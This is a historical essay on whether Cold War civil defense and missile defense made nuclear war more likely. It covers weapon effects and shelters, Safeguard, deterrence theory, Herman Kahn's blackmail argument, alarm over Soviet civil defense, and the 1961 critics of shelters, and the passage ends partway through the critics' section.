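# Cold War civil defense and missile defense: does protection make nuclear war more likely?

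## What the shelter and missile defense disputes were about

For most of the Cold War, American officials argued over how far to protect their own population against a Soviet nuclear attack. Civil defense shields people and industry without stopping the weapons, through measures such as shelters, evacuation plans and stockpiles. Missile defense, then usually called ABM (for anti-ballistic missile), uses radars and interceptors to destroy incoming missiles or their warheads. The United States never built either on the scale its advocates wanted, largely because of cost and doubts that the systems would work. Another objection was that protection might itself bring on a nuclear war.

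*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), an Office of Technology Assessment study that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee requested, presents both sides of the argument over civil defense without endorsing either. Some observers thought civil defense strengthened deterrence because it would make an American threat to retaliate more believable to an enemy. Others thought a vigorous program would lead people to see nuclear war as "survivable" rather than "unthinkable," and that this change of attitude would make war more likely.

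### What a thermonuclear explosion does

The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT. Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, also use nuclear fusion and release far more energy. By the 1970s both superpowers had weapons of roughly one megaton, equivalent to a million tons of TNT.

Heat comes first. About 35 percent of the energy leaves as a flash, which on a clear day can cause third-degree burns 5 miles from a one-megaton explosion. The blast wave follows some seconds later. Engineers measure it as overpressure, the air pressure above normal, in pounds per square inch (psi). The Office of Technology Assessment gave these figures for one megaton bursting 8,000 feet up:

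| Distance | Overpressure | Peak wind | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 miles | 20 psi | 470 mph | Levels reinforced concrete |
| 3.0 miles | 10 psi | 290 mph | Collapses most factories and commercial buildings |
| 4.4 miles | 5 psi | 160 mph | Destroys ordinary houses |
| 5.9 miles | 3 psi | 95 mph | Blows the walls off steel-frame buildings |
| 11.6 miles | 1 psi | 35 mph | Endangers people with flying glass and debris |

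Blast pressure itself seldom kills, because a human body can withstand up to 30 psi. Most blast victims die when a building falls on them or the wind throws them into something.

Fallout forms when the fireball touches the ground, sucks up earth and makes it radioactive. The wind then carries the particles off in a long plume. A one-megaton surface burst in Detroit would drop enough fallout on Cleveland to give acute radiation sickness to anyone without shelter if the wind blew from the northwest, but Cleveland would escape if the wind blew another way. Fallout fades quickly at first. Its intensity falls about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time after the explosion, dropping to a tenth after 7 hours, a hundredth after 49 hours and a thousandth after two weeks. People who can stay under cover for the first days have a good chance of avoiding the worst of it.

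### Fallout shelters and blast shelters

A fallout shelter needs mass between the occupants and the dust outside. Twelve inches of concrete or 18 inches of earth cut gamma radiation by a factor of ten, and a second layer of the same thickness cuts it by ten again. If a week's fallout would deliver 4,000 rem (a measure of biological damage) to someone in the open, an average home basement would cut that to about 400, which is still close to the 450 that kills half the people exposed to it over a short time. Piling 18 inches of dirt against the windows and exposed walls would lower the dose to 40, and another 18 inches would lower it to 4. Civil defense officials often said that fallout protection was cheap.

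Fallout protection helps little if the blast destroys the house. A blast shelter has to withstand pressures of at least 10 psi. Engineers could reasonably build one to withstand 40 or 50 psi, but even the best shelter fails under a direct hit. Some good blast shelters are also poor fallout shelters. A subway station, for example, needs special provision for water and ventilation, because the occupants may have to stay for weeks.

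Fallout shelters and blast shelters differ in strategic effect as well as engineering. Fallout shelters mostly save people at some distance from the explosions, such as those downwind of an attack on missile silos. Blast shelters would save people in the cities, which each side threatened to destroy in order to deter the other. To destroy a shelter built to withstand 40 psi of blast pressure, an attacker must also detonate the weapon at a lower altitude, which reduces the area over which it destroys ordinary buildings.

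A cheaper alternative was to evacuate people before an attack, which American planners in the 1970s called crisis relocation. It required several days of warning, so a president would have to order it during the crisis. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the order might itself increase the perceived threat of war and destabilize the crisis.

### What an interceptor does

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fires its engines for three to five minutes, coasts through space for most of its flight, and drops its warhead through the atmosphere in under a minute. A defender can try to hit it in any of these phases (American Physical Society, *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, 2025).

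Safeguard, the only missile defense system the United States put into operation during the Cold War, was designed to have two chances to stop an incoming warhead. According to Lang (2017), in the Army account *SMDC History*, a large radar in North Dakota detected warheads at long range and passed their paths to a second radar, which tracked them and guided the interceptors. The long-range Spartan targeted warheads above the atmosphere, and the short-range Sprint targeted those that got through. Both interceptors carried nuclear warheads. Brookings gives Spartan a yield of 5 megatons and a range of about 465 miles, and Sprint a yield of a few kilotons at most and a range of 25 miles. Spartan's large explosion made up for poor aim. A contemporary account, Time's *Nuclear Physics*, explained that a burst of X-rays could destroy a missile at a distance, without a direct hit. Safeguard had 100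 interceptors, while the Soviet Union had more than a thousand long-range missiles.

### The strategists' terms

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them, such as a Soviet attack on American missiles still in their silos. Retaliation is the answering attack by whatever forces survive, such as a submarine at sea that the attacker could not find. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a defense research institute, argued that a country deters attack by being able to retaliate after a first strike. Matching the enemy's arsenal is not enough, he wrote, if one old bomb could destroy many jets and missiles on the ground.

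Counterforce means aiming at the enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, announced such a policy for a war in Europe in his "No Cities" speech (1962). He soon backed away from it, partly because the Air Force's requests had no obvious limit, with its commanders wanting some 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs.

His staff replaced it with a simpler standard, that the United States should still be able to destroy half of Soviet industry and 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population after a surprise attack. When both sides can do damage on this scale to each other, they are in mutual vulnerability. The specific figures had little basis. William Kaufmann, a McNamara aide, admitted in 1996 that the policy was "a white lie" meant mainly to fend off the Air Force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001).

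McNamara called this capability Assured Destruction. He also set a second aim, Damage Limiting, which he defined in a draft memorandum to President Johnson as using both offensive and defensive means to reduce the harm an enemy could do. Shelters and interceptors serve this second aim. The two aims conflict because if one side limits damage well enough, the other side loses its assured destruction. In the same memorandum, McNamara observed that the Soviets seemed to view American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Americans viewed Soviet forces.

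Extended deterrence is a threat to use nuclear weapons on behalf of an ally. The usual example is West Berlin, a Western enclave deep inside East Germany that NATO could not hold with conventional forces against a determined Soviet assault. The threat had an obvious weakness, since carrying it out would expose New York and Chicago to Soviet retaliation.

Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side gains by striking first when war seems near. If two air forces are each parked on a few open runways, whichever takes off first wins, and both commanders know this and know that the other knows it. Moving the bombs to submarines removes most of the pressure to strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players could reason their way into war like this, as each one's fear increased the other's. In *The Strategy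 of Conflict*, he pointed out that considering surprise attack could reverse the usual case for limiting missile numbers, because deterrence depends on how many missiles would survive the enemy's first strike.

### From the first hydrogen bombs to the end of the Cold War

Most of the civil defense dates here come from the Office of Technology Assessment and the National Park Service's *Civil Defense Through Eisenhower*. The missile defense dates come from the U.S. Naval Institute (2009), Lang and, for 1983, the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*.

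- 1952: The United States explodes the first hydrogen bomb, of about 10 megatons, in the Pacific.
- 1953: A Soviet thermonuclear test makes short evacuations and modest city shelters look useless.
- March 1, 1954: Castle Bravo, a 15-megaton American test, spreads lethal fallout far beyond the blast.
- 1956: The U.S. Army begins Nike-Zeus, its first formal ABM program.
- 1957–58: The Gaither committee urges fallout shelters on President Eisenhower, whose administration refuses to fund mass construction.
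- 1961: During the Berlin crisis President Kennedy proposes fallout shelters for the whole population; Congress authorizes only the survey and stocking of existing space.
- 1967: McNamara explains to a bemused Soviet premier, in the National Security Archive (2021) account, why missile defenses are destabilizing, and three months later announces an American one.
- 1969: President Nixon replaces that city defense with Safeguard, which is to protect missile bases.
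- 1972: The ABM Treaty restricts both superpowers to limited defenses.
- 1975–76: Safeguard reaches full operation on September 28, 1975, and ends on February 10, 1976.
- Mid-1970s: Federal officials begin planning for crisis relocation.
- Early 1980s: Some local governments refuse to take part in it.
- 1983: President Reagan proposes the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a layered shield against missiles.
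- 1991: The Soviet Union dissolves.

### Four routes from protection to war

The charge that protection makes war more likely contains four separate claims, which differ in whose behavior is supposed to change.

One claim is that protection leads leaders to run more risks. A president who expects most Americans to survive might stand firmer over Berlin or escalate sooner. This is called emboldenment, and it depends on what the president believes about the shelters, whether or not they would work. Crisis records could help test the claim by showing whether anyone involved brought up shelters or casualty estimates, and whether that changed the decision. If no one did, that would count against the claim, but only weakly, because American leaders never had much protection. The Office of Technology Assessment found more than enough shelter space on paper for everyone in the country, but said that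 "no one at all" considered American civil defense effective. The claim is also awkward for both sides, because what critics call recklessness is close to what supporters call credibility. They disagree about whether the opponent then backs down.

Shelters might also make war more likely in two steps, by making the public more willing to tolerate it and thereby weakening some restraint on the government. Surveys can test the first step, but people who already expect war are the most likely to build a shelter, so a difference in opinion between owners and non-owners proves little unless researchers know what the owners thought beforehand. The second step needs evidence that officials noticed public opinion and acted on it. Shelters could also have the opposite effect and make the public less willing to tolerate war. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that McNamara's talk of fighting a limited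 nuclear war frightened Americans because it made such a war sound all too likely. That account is retrospective, concerns a speech about targeting, and has no polling to support it, so it shows little more than that such a reaction is possible.

A third claim is that protection frightens the adversary into reacting. McNamara gave the standard version in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), warning that a heavy American system would strongly motivate the Soviets to build enough offensive weapons to cancel it. The American Physical Society adds that a defense against nuclear missiles protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect, but rivals respond at once. The society asserts this more than it argues for it, since its study is about engineering. Evidence on the claim would come from Soviet documents and the timing of Soviet programs, but it is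 hard to establish whether Moscow would have built the same missiles anyway.

The last claim is that even an imperfect missile defense increases the advantage of striking first. Interceptors that a full attack would overwhelm might cope with the few, uncoordinated missiles a country could launch after a first strike against it. Whether the claim holds depends partly on arithmetic (how many warheads survive and how many get through) and partly on whether real war planners made the same calculations and cared about the results.

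Any of these can be true while another is false. Moscow could be alarmed by an evacuation plan that no American official believed in. Something like the reverse happened in the 1970s, when a debate over how well Soviet evacuation would work prompted Americans to discuss a similar plan, though nobody in Washington knew how Soviet leaders rated their own. Shelters might reassure the public while a president who has read the casualty estimates stays as cautious as before. The advantage of striking first could also grow without anyone feeling bolder, since the leader most likely to act on it is a frightened one who is convinced that war is coming anyway.

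The kind of protection also matters. Basement shelters built over ten years of peace give an adversary little reason for alarm at any one time, but evacuating cities during a confrontation could look like the last preparation before an attack. Interceptors raise the first-strike problem more directly than either shelters or evacuation.

Expected deaths are the probability of war multiplied by the deaths if it occurs, so a measure that halves the deaths increases expected deaths only if it more than doubles the chance of war. In 1978 the CIA estimated that a few days of evacuation and sheltering could cut Soviet casualties by more than half, from a worst case of well over 100 million. The same year, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that evacuation might hold Soviet deaths to between 25 and 35 million, or some 50 million if the United States targeted the evacuees. An adversary's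 reaction can therefore reduce the number of lives saved as well as raise the risk of war. A Soviet decision to build more warheads would make a war worse, but that alone would not show that it made war more likely.

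## The case that vulnerability invites nuclear blackmail

Supporters of shelters and missile defense argued that leaving a population unprotected was itself dangerous because it invited nuclear blackmail. If one superpower could survive a nuclear war much better than the other, they reasoned, it could win concessions by threatening war, without having to fight.

The best-known advocate of this view was Herman Kahn, a RAND analyst who turned his Princeton lectures into *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In 1958 a Rockefeller Brothers Fund panel urged Washington to treat civil defense as part of its overall strategic posture and to start building fallout shelters. Leo Hoegh, Eisenhower's civil defense director, pressed similar arguments on him. Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, physicists who had worked on the wartime bomb project, also campaigned for shelters. Wigner worried in particular about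 an enemy that would evacuate its cities before making demands.

Kahn first had to dispute the common belief that a nuclear war would kill everyone. In 1955 fifty-two Nobel laureates had signed a declaration that nations must renounce force or "cease to exist." Kahn complained that it did not distinguish between attacker and defender, or between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres. In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Kahn (1959) reported that a RAND study had found that a thermonuclear war would be a catastrophe, in some ways unprecedented, but a limited one. The blackmail argument depends on the damage being limited. If everyone dies whatever the preparations, neither side can be better placed to survive, and shelters are irrelevant to bargaining. But if the toll could be 10 million or 100 million, a difference between the two countries might matter a great deal.

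Kahn also thought Soviet leaders took survival more seriously than Americans did. The Soviet Union had lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War, and the Germans had occupied territory holding about 40 percent of its people and industry. It had rebuilt in six years, as John Wohlstetter (2010) recounts in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of excerpts with commentary. The magazine editors who introduced a 1960 article by Kahn wrote that if Americans believed in mutual annihilation and the Soviets did not, the result could be "a Pearl Harbor or an Armageddon." Even if both sides trusted the balance of terror, they added, an aggressor could still stage "an unlimited number of Munichs," a reference to the 1938 agreement in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

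### Kahn's three types of deterrence

Kahn divided deterrence by what it was supposed to prevent. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, and the book of the same year used these categories:

- Type I deters a direct attack on the United States.
- Type II uses strategic threats to deter extreme provocations short of that, such as a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.
- Type III, or "tit-for-tat" deterrence, makes smaller aggressions unprofitable through limited responses, military or otherwise.

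An unprotected country can deter a direct attack if enough of its weapons survive to retaliate. Deterring an invasion of Europe is harder, because the United States would have to start the nuclear exchange. A president who expected Soviet retaliation to kill most Americans would probably not give the order, and Soviet leaders could work this out. Kahn concluded that a threat to fight for an ally is believable only if the country making it could survive carrying it out.

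Without that ability, Kahn wrote, the United States would in effect have signed a nonaggression treaty with the Soviets, with "almost 200,000,000 American hostages to guarantee performance." He imagined a new Berlin crisis in which the Soviets gradually increased pressure on the city. American negotiators would hint at something very violent without saying what, because no specific threat would be credible. Moscow would then offer them a face-saving way to lose Berlin.

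Kahn's own account of the crisis, however, contains an alternative. If the United States refused the face-saving formula and made the Soviets take Berlin openly, the humiliation would frighten NATO into rearming, and American defense budgets might rise to $100 billion a year. The Soviets would then lose the larger contest despite gaining Berlin. Kahn was thinking of the Korean War, during which Congress raised the defense budget from about $16 billion to an authorized $60 billion. A country without shelters could still threaten such a buildup. Kahn thought this gave Americans strong leverage they did not know they had, which suggests that a vulnerable United States had more bargaining power than the hostage comparison implies.

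American shelters would also do little for America's allies. Kahn wrote that allies must believe they too could survive a general war. They would find a credible American nuclear threat too dangerous to live with, but could not rely on a threat they did not believe. In the passages Wohlstetter collected, Kahn wanted the West to have "safe-looking" conventional forces to respond to minor and moderate provocations.

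### How much the advocates conceded to their critics

Critics said that a protected government would take a harder line. Kahn agreed, since that was part of the purpose. An unsigned typescript, *Notes on Herman Kahn*, sets out the reasoning. Soviet nuclear forces existed to deter a rational American president from striking first. Making an American first strike credible in some situation, such as an invasion of Europe, therefore meant making Soviet leaders doubt that their forces would deter it in that situation.

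Kahn went further in 1976, in testimony at the hearing published as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976). He said that perhaps the most important role of civil defense was to protect people the enemy was not aiming at. He was prepared to believe that this reduced deterrence, but he would do it anyway. When he studied how to attack the Soviet Union, he said, he wanted to keep Moscow and Leningrad intact because they were his two biggest assets. Anything the Soviets did to stop those cities from becoming "bonus targets" made it easier for him to plan a war against the Soviets.

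On Kahn's reasoning, besides making their owners firmer, shelters can make it easier for the enemy to contemplate an attack, because an attacker who spares the cities can still hold them hostage afterward. This second effect is the larger concession, and Kahn accepted it because he thought a surprise attack on cities was already heavily deterred, and unlikely in any case. He told the committee that several polls around 1960 had asked defense analysts how a nuclear war would probably begin. Almost all of them described a tense crisis that got out of control and called a surprise attack on cities the least likely beginning. They also admitted to spending about 90 percent of their effort on surprise attacks on cities, because that was the easiest case to study.

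Kahn wanted to limit how threatening the United States looked. He wrote that it should not make the Soviets more insecure than necessary, in case they preferred "a fearful end" to endless fear. He also warned that a force vulnerable to a first strike could both tempt and frighten the enemy into attacking. But he gave no rule for when a policy meant to look credible would start to look like preparation for an attack. The next two sections discuss the critics' argument that this line is hard to find.

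### One side evacuates and the other cannot

The most concrete version of the blackmail argument involved evacuation. Most of its steps come from Kahn and Nitze's 1976 testimony to the Joint Committee on Defense Production, and the rest come from studies of evacuation.

1. A confrontation builds over days or weeks. Kahn said his colleagues at the Hudson Institute, the research organization he directed, could not write a credible scenario for nuclear war without such a period. The warning would come from the newspapers, with no need for secret intelligence. He added that they would also have found the outbreak of the First World War implausible, so their failure to imagine a sudden war did not rule one out.

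2. One government sends its city dwellers to the countryside. As the Office of Technology Assessment explained, evacuation costs little in peacetime because most of the spending comes after the order. It does need detailed plans for routes, destinations and food. A government that had made them could move its people in a few days.

3. The other government cannot follow. Many of its citizens would leave anyway, as American survey respondents said they would, and their departure could block any official evacuation. Most of the population remains in or near the targets.

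4. The evacuated side makes a demand. Each government tells the other that nothing at stake is worth a thermonuclear war, so one of them has to be reasonable, "and it isn't going to be me." The side whose people are out of the cities can say this more convincingly.

5. The other side gives way.

Kahn's version of the argument requires only that Soviet leaders believe the evacuation would work and that the Americans know they believe it. A Soviet attack would destroy the United States almost as thoroughly even if that belief were mistaken, so Washington would have the same reason to back down. This makes the argument harder to refute on technical grounds, because proof that the evacuees would die of fallout would not show that Soviet leaders knew it.

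The scenario is weakest in assuming that the threatened side would give in to the demand. That side could instead start its own late and disorderly evacuation, wait, or attack while the other side's evacuees were still on the roads, the danger that most worried critics. In a paper submitted with his testimony, Kahn and two Hudson colleagues, William Brown and William Schneider, explained why waiting might work, although they were writing about mobilization in general. They observed that governments cannot keep large numbers of people mobilized for long, which gives the enemy an incentive "to play a waiting game." Before the First World War, every power understood that mobilization was temporary and so made sense only if war was about to start.

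An evacuated country has a severe form of the same problem. Its factories are short of workers, and its city dwellers are living in schools and strangers' houses. After some weeks, the government has to attack, settle for less, or publicly send everyone home. The blackmail works if the other side loses its nerve first, but nothing in the scenario explains why it would.

Kahn and his colleagues seem to have expected a slower contest. In their main scenario, an uprising in East Germany gets out of control, deserting army units cross into West Germany, and NATO and Soviet forces become involved. Both governments then step back from a nuclear war that neither is ready for and spend six months to two years building weapons, missile defenses and shelters as fast as they can. The side that mobilizes better wins the next round of diplomacy without fighting. Kahn and his colleagues also described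 degrees of urgency for the emergency programs at the start of such a crisis. In the most extreme, called Desperate, the authorities might pack evacuees into overcrowded railroad boxcars and accept that some would be hurt.

They proposed spending modestly in peacetime on plans, research and trained staff, so that the United States could expand its civil defense quickly if it had to. This would narrow the gap in the evacuation scenario, because a country that can respond to an evacuation with its own is harder to bully. In a serious crisis, though, both superpowers might then evacuate their cities at the same time.

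### Brennan's case for missile defense

Donald Brennan, a strategist who also worked with the Hudson Institute, wanted to end the vulnerability of both sides. In *The case for missile defense*, published in *Foreign Affairs* during the dispute over Safeguard, Brennan (1969) favored much larger defenses meant to save lives. He objected that Safeguard would protect retaliatory missiles, which held other people's lives hostage to keep Americans safe.

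He thought both superpowers should build such defenses instead of more offensive missiles. He argued that war could happen despite deterrence and that the world had so far been lucky, so Americans and Russians had a common interest in limiting the damage. He also rejected the complaint that missile defense would take money from schools and cities, because he thought the money would otherwise go to offensive weapons. He expected the Soviets to agree to build defenses instead, since they had historically put defense ahead of offense.

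Kahn wanted an American threat on behalf of Europe to be credible, which required the United States to survive a war in tolerable shape whatever happened to the Soviet Union. Brennan, by contrast, was content for Soviet citizens to be as safe as Americans. The equal protection he proposed would deny Moscow a one-sided advantage, which directly answers the blackmail argument. But it would do less to reassure an American ally, because a better protected Soviet Union would also have less to fear from starting a conflict in Europe.

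The proposal would work only if offensive forces were small enough for the defenses to handle. Kahn himself had written in 1960 that missile defense seemed unlikely to do well against a massive Soviet attack. If both countries built defenses and then added missiles to overwhelm them, each would have paid for both without becoming any safer.

Wildavsky (1969) noted in *The Politics of ABM* that most supporters of missile defense had believed in nuclear deterrence but were now attacking the doctrine. Their opponents, often people on the left who had distrusted deterrence, had become its firmest defenders. In *Redefining "Stability" for the New Post-Cold War Era*, Payne (2021) traces how the opponents' view shaped the usual vocabulary, in which anything that protected people from retaliation was "destabilizing." He objects that this label took for granted the point in dispute, that no sensible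 leader would risk nuclear retaliation for anything less than national survival, when the advocates of defense were worried about a leader who might.

### The alarm over Soviet civil defense

By the mid-1970s some of these advocates believed the evacuation scenario described a real Soviet advantage. In his annual report for 1976, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned of an "asymmetry." The Soviets planned to evacuate their cities, were building shelters in outlying areas and required civil defense training for well over half the population. A deputy minister of defense ran the program.

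Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, described to the Joint Committee on Defense Production how the Soviets might strike American nuclear forces but spare the cities. An American president could order the surviving forces to retaliate, but the Soviets would then destroy an unprotected American population. That threat would discourage the president from retaliating. Since Soviet citizens would be better protected, the United States could not deter Moscow with an equivalent threat. Nitze thought an American civil defense program would be the cheapest and quickest way to correct this imbalance, but he judged it politically impossible at the time.

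In a *Foreign Affairs* article that January, Nitze had cited Soviet civil defense manuals that put losses at 3 to 4 percent of the population, or roughly 8 to 10 million people, even after a direct attack on cities. Thomas K. Jones, a Boeing manager who testified to the same committee in November, argued that Soviet factories could protect their machinery and resume production after an attack. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, wrote in a 1977 *Commentary* essay that the Soviet Union could lose 30 million people and be no worse off in human casualties than in 1945.

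The official estimates were much less favorable to the Soviets and varied with the warning time and what the United States targeted. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the 1978 studies by the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA).

| Estimate | Conditions | Soviet losses |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals cited by Nitze | Full evacuation and shelter | 3–4 percent of the population |
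| CIA | Worst case | Well over 100 million killed or injured |
| CIA | A few days to evacuate and shelter | More than 50 percent lower |
| CIA | A week of preparation | "Low tens of millions" killed or injured |
| ACDA | Evacuation | 25–35 million dead |
| ACDA | Evacuation, with evacuees targeted | About 50 million dead |

The CIA's estimate that a week of preparation could save tens of millions of people gives the alarm some support. ACDA was more skeptical about how much protection Moscow could count on. It calculated that blast shelters might reduce deaths by 20 percent, and that the United States could cancel that reduction by aiming additional weapons. A Soviet leader would have had to trust that the evacuation would go smoothly, that the Americans would let it finish, and that they would not then bomb the places where the evacuees had gone.

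The CIA also addressed the question of blackmail. It judged that Soviet leaders could not be confident in how much protection their civil defenses would provide, and that these defenses would not embolden them to accept a higher risk of nuclear attack. The agency made this estimate without access to what the leaders said in private, but it took the program seriously and thought it could save a great many lives.

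Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the 1976 hearing, was skeptical of the alleged Soviet lead because he had heard alarming claims of gaps before. He asked why the administration was cutting the American civil defense budget by about a quarter if the lead mattered so much. He also asked whether the Soviet program showed a willingness to wage nuclear war or a fear that American strength would bring one about. The published Soviet material does not settle this. *Civil Defense* (Yegorov, Shlyakhov and Alabin, 1970), a textbook with a print run of 500,000, described the program as a response to the arms race and the aggressive policy of the "imperialist states." A government could print that whether it planned to bully its rivals or feared them. Such manuals were also meant to persuade Soviet citizens to take part, which is a reason to distrust their optimistic casualty figures.

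The Federation of American Scientists, which favored arms control, raised a stronger objection. It asked why the Soviet Union, if it intended to threaten a nuclear war and survive it, had agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to give up missile defenses around every city except Moscow. The Federation also pointed out that Soviet civil defense literature discussed maintaining wartime production, which made little sense for a war with the United States that would be over quickly. The treaty is not conclusive evidence, since Soviet leaders may have doubted that their interceptors would work or feared American ones more. But a government relying on its ability to survive a nuclear war would have had good reason to keep the option of defending its cities.

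Later archival research makes it harder to read Soviet shelters and civil defense manuals as evidence of a strategy of blackmail. In *Armageddon Insurance* (2019), the historian Edward Geist used Russian and Ukrainian archives to compare Soviet and American civil defense. He concluded that both superpowers tried and mostly failed to prepare their societies for nuclear war, and that struggles between institutions pursuing their own interests shaped the programs more than strategic calculation did. His findings do not establish what every Soviet leader believed about evacuation.

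No Soviet threat that the advocates described relied on shelters. In the Berlin dispute, by Kahn's own account, Soviet officials said they would kill American soldiers, burn American tanks and deter all-out war with rockets trained on American cities. The 1976 Hudson Institute paper described Soviet mobilization down to the registration numbers that showed where each truck had to report. Its examples from real crises were Cuba, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and it did not mention an evacuated city in any of them. There was every reason to include such an example if one was known.

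### Unequal vulnerability and unequal resolve

A simple calculation helps to separate what the advocates needed to prove from what they assumed. Suppose that a government can either give way in a crisis or hold firm and risk war. If holding firm keeps what is in dispute unless war comes, then it is worth doing as long as the chance of war is below

value of what is in dispute ÷ losses in a war.

A numerical example shows how unequal vulnerability can produce unequal resolve, as the advocates argue. Suppose both sides value Berlin at 5 on a common scale. In a war, the side with full cities would lose 100 and the side that has evacuated would lose 25. The side with full cities should give way once the risk of war passes 5 percent, while the evacuated side can hold out until 20 percent.

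Evacuation is not the only thing that can give one side an advantage. If the side with full cities values Berlin at 20, it can also hold out until the risk of war reaches 20 percent, and the evacuation gives its opponent no advantage. If both sides would lose 100 but one cares four times as much about the outcome, that side has the advantage even without shelters. The calculation also treats 25 million deaths as a quarter as bad as 100 million. A leader who regards both as the end of his country will be no more willing to risk war at the lower toll. Kahn spent much of his career arguing that leaders should care about that difference, and the blackmail argument holds only if they do so during a crisis.

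The Soviet Union made its threats over Berlin from the weaker position. Nitze testified that its first intercontinental missiles became operational in 1960, and Kahn recalled that the United States had about 2,000 bombers. Moscow could therefore threaten war without being better able to survive one. It may have needed that advantage for its threats to succeed, since the Western powers stayed in West Berlin. Advocates of the blackmail argument can argue that the threats failed because the Americans were stronger. But the Hudson paper overstated the effect of American superiority when it claimed that it had "almost totally deterred" the Soviets from using military power for diplomatic ends in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Those years included the Berlin ultimatum, the Berlin Wall and the missiles in Cuba.

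American shelters might still have helped in such a crisis by making Washington willing to run a greater risk. Stronger conventional forces in Germany could also have helped, by giving a president other ways to respond over Berlin before he had to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

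## The case that shelters make war more likely

Supporters of shelters hoped that a protected country would stand firmer in a crisis. Critics agreed that it would, but thought this firmness would help start a war. The argument became widely known in the autumn of 1961, after President Kennedy, during the Berlin crisis, urged Americans to prepare for fallout.

A group of 180 professors at Harvard, MIT and three other Boston-area universities published an open letter to Kennedy on November 10 in a New York Times advertisement they paid for themselves. The Texas Observer (1961) reprinted much of it. The professors compared the shelter program to a quack cure for cancer, which may not hurt the patient directly but keeps him away from a competent doctor while the disease spreads. They wrote that Americans who wrongly believed they could survive would be more willing to "go to the brink" and would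 put less effort into easing tension. Nearly 200 professors in Cleveland soon sent Kennedy a similar letter, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Denounce Plans for Shelters* (1961).

Gerard Piel, the publisher of Scientific American, attacked the program the same day in a San Francisco talk, which he published as *The Illusion of Civil Defense* (1961). A magazine version followed in Britain, and Schwartz (1961) reviewed it for the Harvard Crimson in *The Illusion of Civil Defence*. According to the review, Piel saw a "delicate paradox" in a program that was meant to reduce deaths in an attack but might make an attack more likely.

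Critics had several arguments that shelters make war more likely, and they often made them all at once. They said that shelters do nothing for retaliation, so they could help only a government that might strike first, and that shelters teach citizens to think of war as survivable. They also expected the Soviet Union to respond by adding weapons or attacking early. Usually they insisted as well that shelters would not work. *The monster hoax of civil defense* (Light, 1961) opened a series in the National Guardian, a left-wing weekly, under the headline "Shelters won't protect or deter." Two weeks later, Light moved on to the danger of an American first strike in *The 'strike first' madness, and how it's being peddled*.

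### Retaliation works without shelters

Arthur Waskow, a former congressional aide, set out the strategic argument most fully in *Civil Defense: Both Red and Dead* (1961), a pamphlet from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization. He described a split inside the Pentagon. Most Air Force officers believed that a nuclear war could be a duel between military forces, and they wanted civil defense to keep the population out of the way. Many Army and Navy officers thought that such a war would quickly get out of control. They preferred what Waskow called a stable deterrent, in which each superpower keeps a small retaliatory force that the other cannot destroy, such as missile submarines, and leaves its own people unprotected.

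When both populations are unprotected, they serve as hostages. Neither side would dare to strike first, but either would be willing to strike second because it would have nothing left to lose. A government that shelters its own people is trying to stop them from being hostages.

Roger Hagan, a Harvard teaching fellow who edited a newsletter on peace and foreign policy, made the same point in The Nation. Hagan (1961) argued that shelters would add almost nothing to the threat of retaliation, because the Soviets knew that American missiles could still be launched after most Americans were dead. But he thought shelters might help convince Moscow that the United States would attack over something smaller, such as East German interference with the roads to Berlin. Kahn had drawn the same distinction, but he wanted shelters because they could make that threat more convincing.

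Waskow's claim that shelters add nothing to retaliation assumes that a president would have nothing left to lose after a Soviet attack. That is true if the attack destroys the country, but not if the Soviets spare the cities, as in the case Nitze later described. In that case, shelters could make retaliation more believable. Waskow argued that a limited nuclear war could not stay limited. He expected the first explosions to cut communications, leaving commanders to guess what had happened, and some would fire at cities for revenge. Without that prediction, his claim about shelters fails.

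Piel's argument was open to the same criticism. He acknowledged that military planners recommended fallout shelters because they expected an attack on bases, which would expose most people only to fallout. Schwartz complained that Piel never discussed how well shelters would work in such an attack. Piel instead described the destruction of a large city, where no responsible official claimed that shelters could protect people from the heat and blast.

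Even if shelters add nothing to deterrence, a government may build them to save lives. In a letter asking Congress for money, Kennedy (1962) said Washington had a responsibility to "minimize loss of life" if an attack came. Hagan said he would have urged full cooperation with even a partly effective program if protecting civilians had been its only purpose. He thought it had another purpose, because a congressional committee under Chet Holifield, the leading advocate of shelters in the House, had emphasized the deterrent value of civil defense after hearings in 1959.

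Waskow's account of the strategists gives some reason to doubt that the Kennedy program was preparation for a first strike. He wrote that those who expected the Soviets to open a war by attacking American bases wanted fallout shelters for everyone, while those who wanted the option of an American first strike asked for blast shelters and for evacuation before an ultimatum. Kennedy's program consisted of fallout shelters. But fallout shelters would also help against a weak Soviet reply to an American attack, and Waskow noted that officials called the program only a first step. A better test is whether officials planning the first use of nuclear weapons asked for more civil defense, or held back because they lacked it.

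### Citizens who think they can survive

With their quack-cure comparison, the professors claimed that people who feel protected will accept more dangerous policies and that a country busy with shelters will neglect diplomacy. Otto Klineberg, a Columbia professor who contributed to a 1962 pamphlet by eight academics, likewise feared that shelters would "reduce our will to find a peaceful solution," according to Real Time 1960s' *Specialists Cast Doubt on National Shelter Program*.

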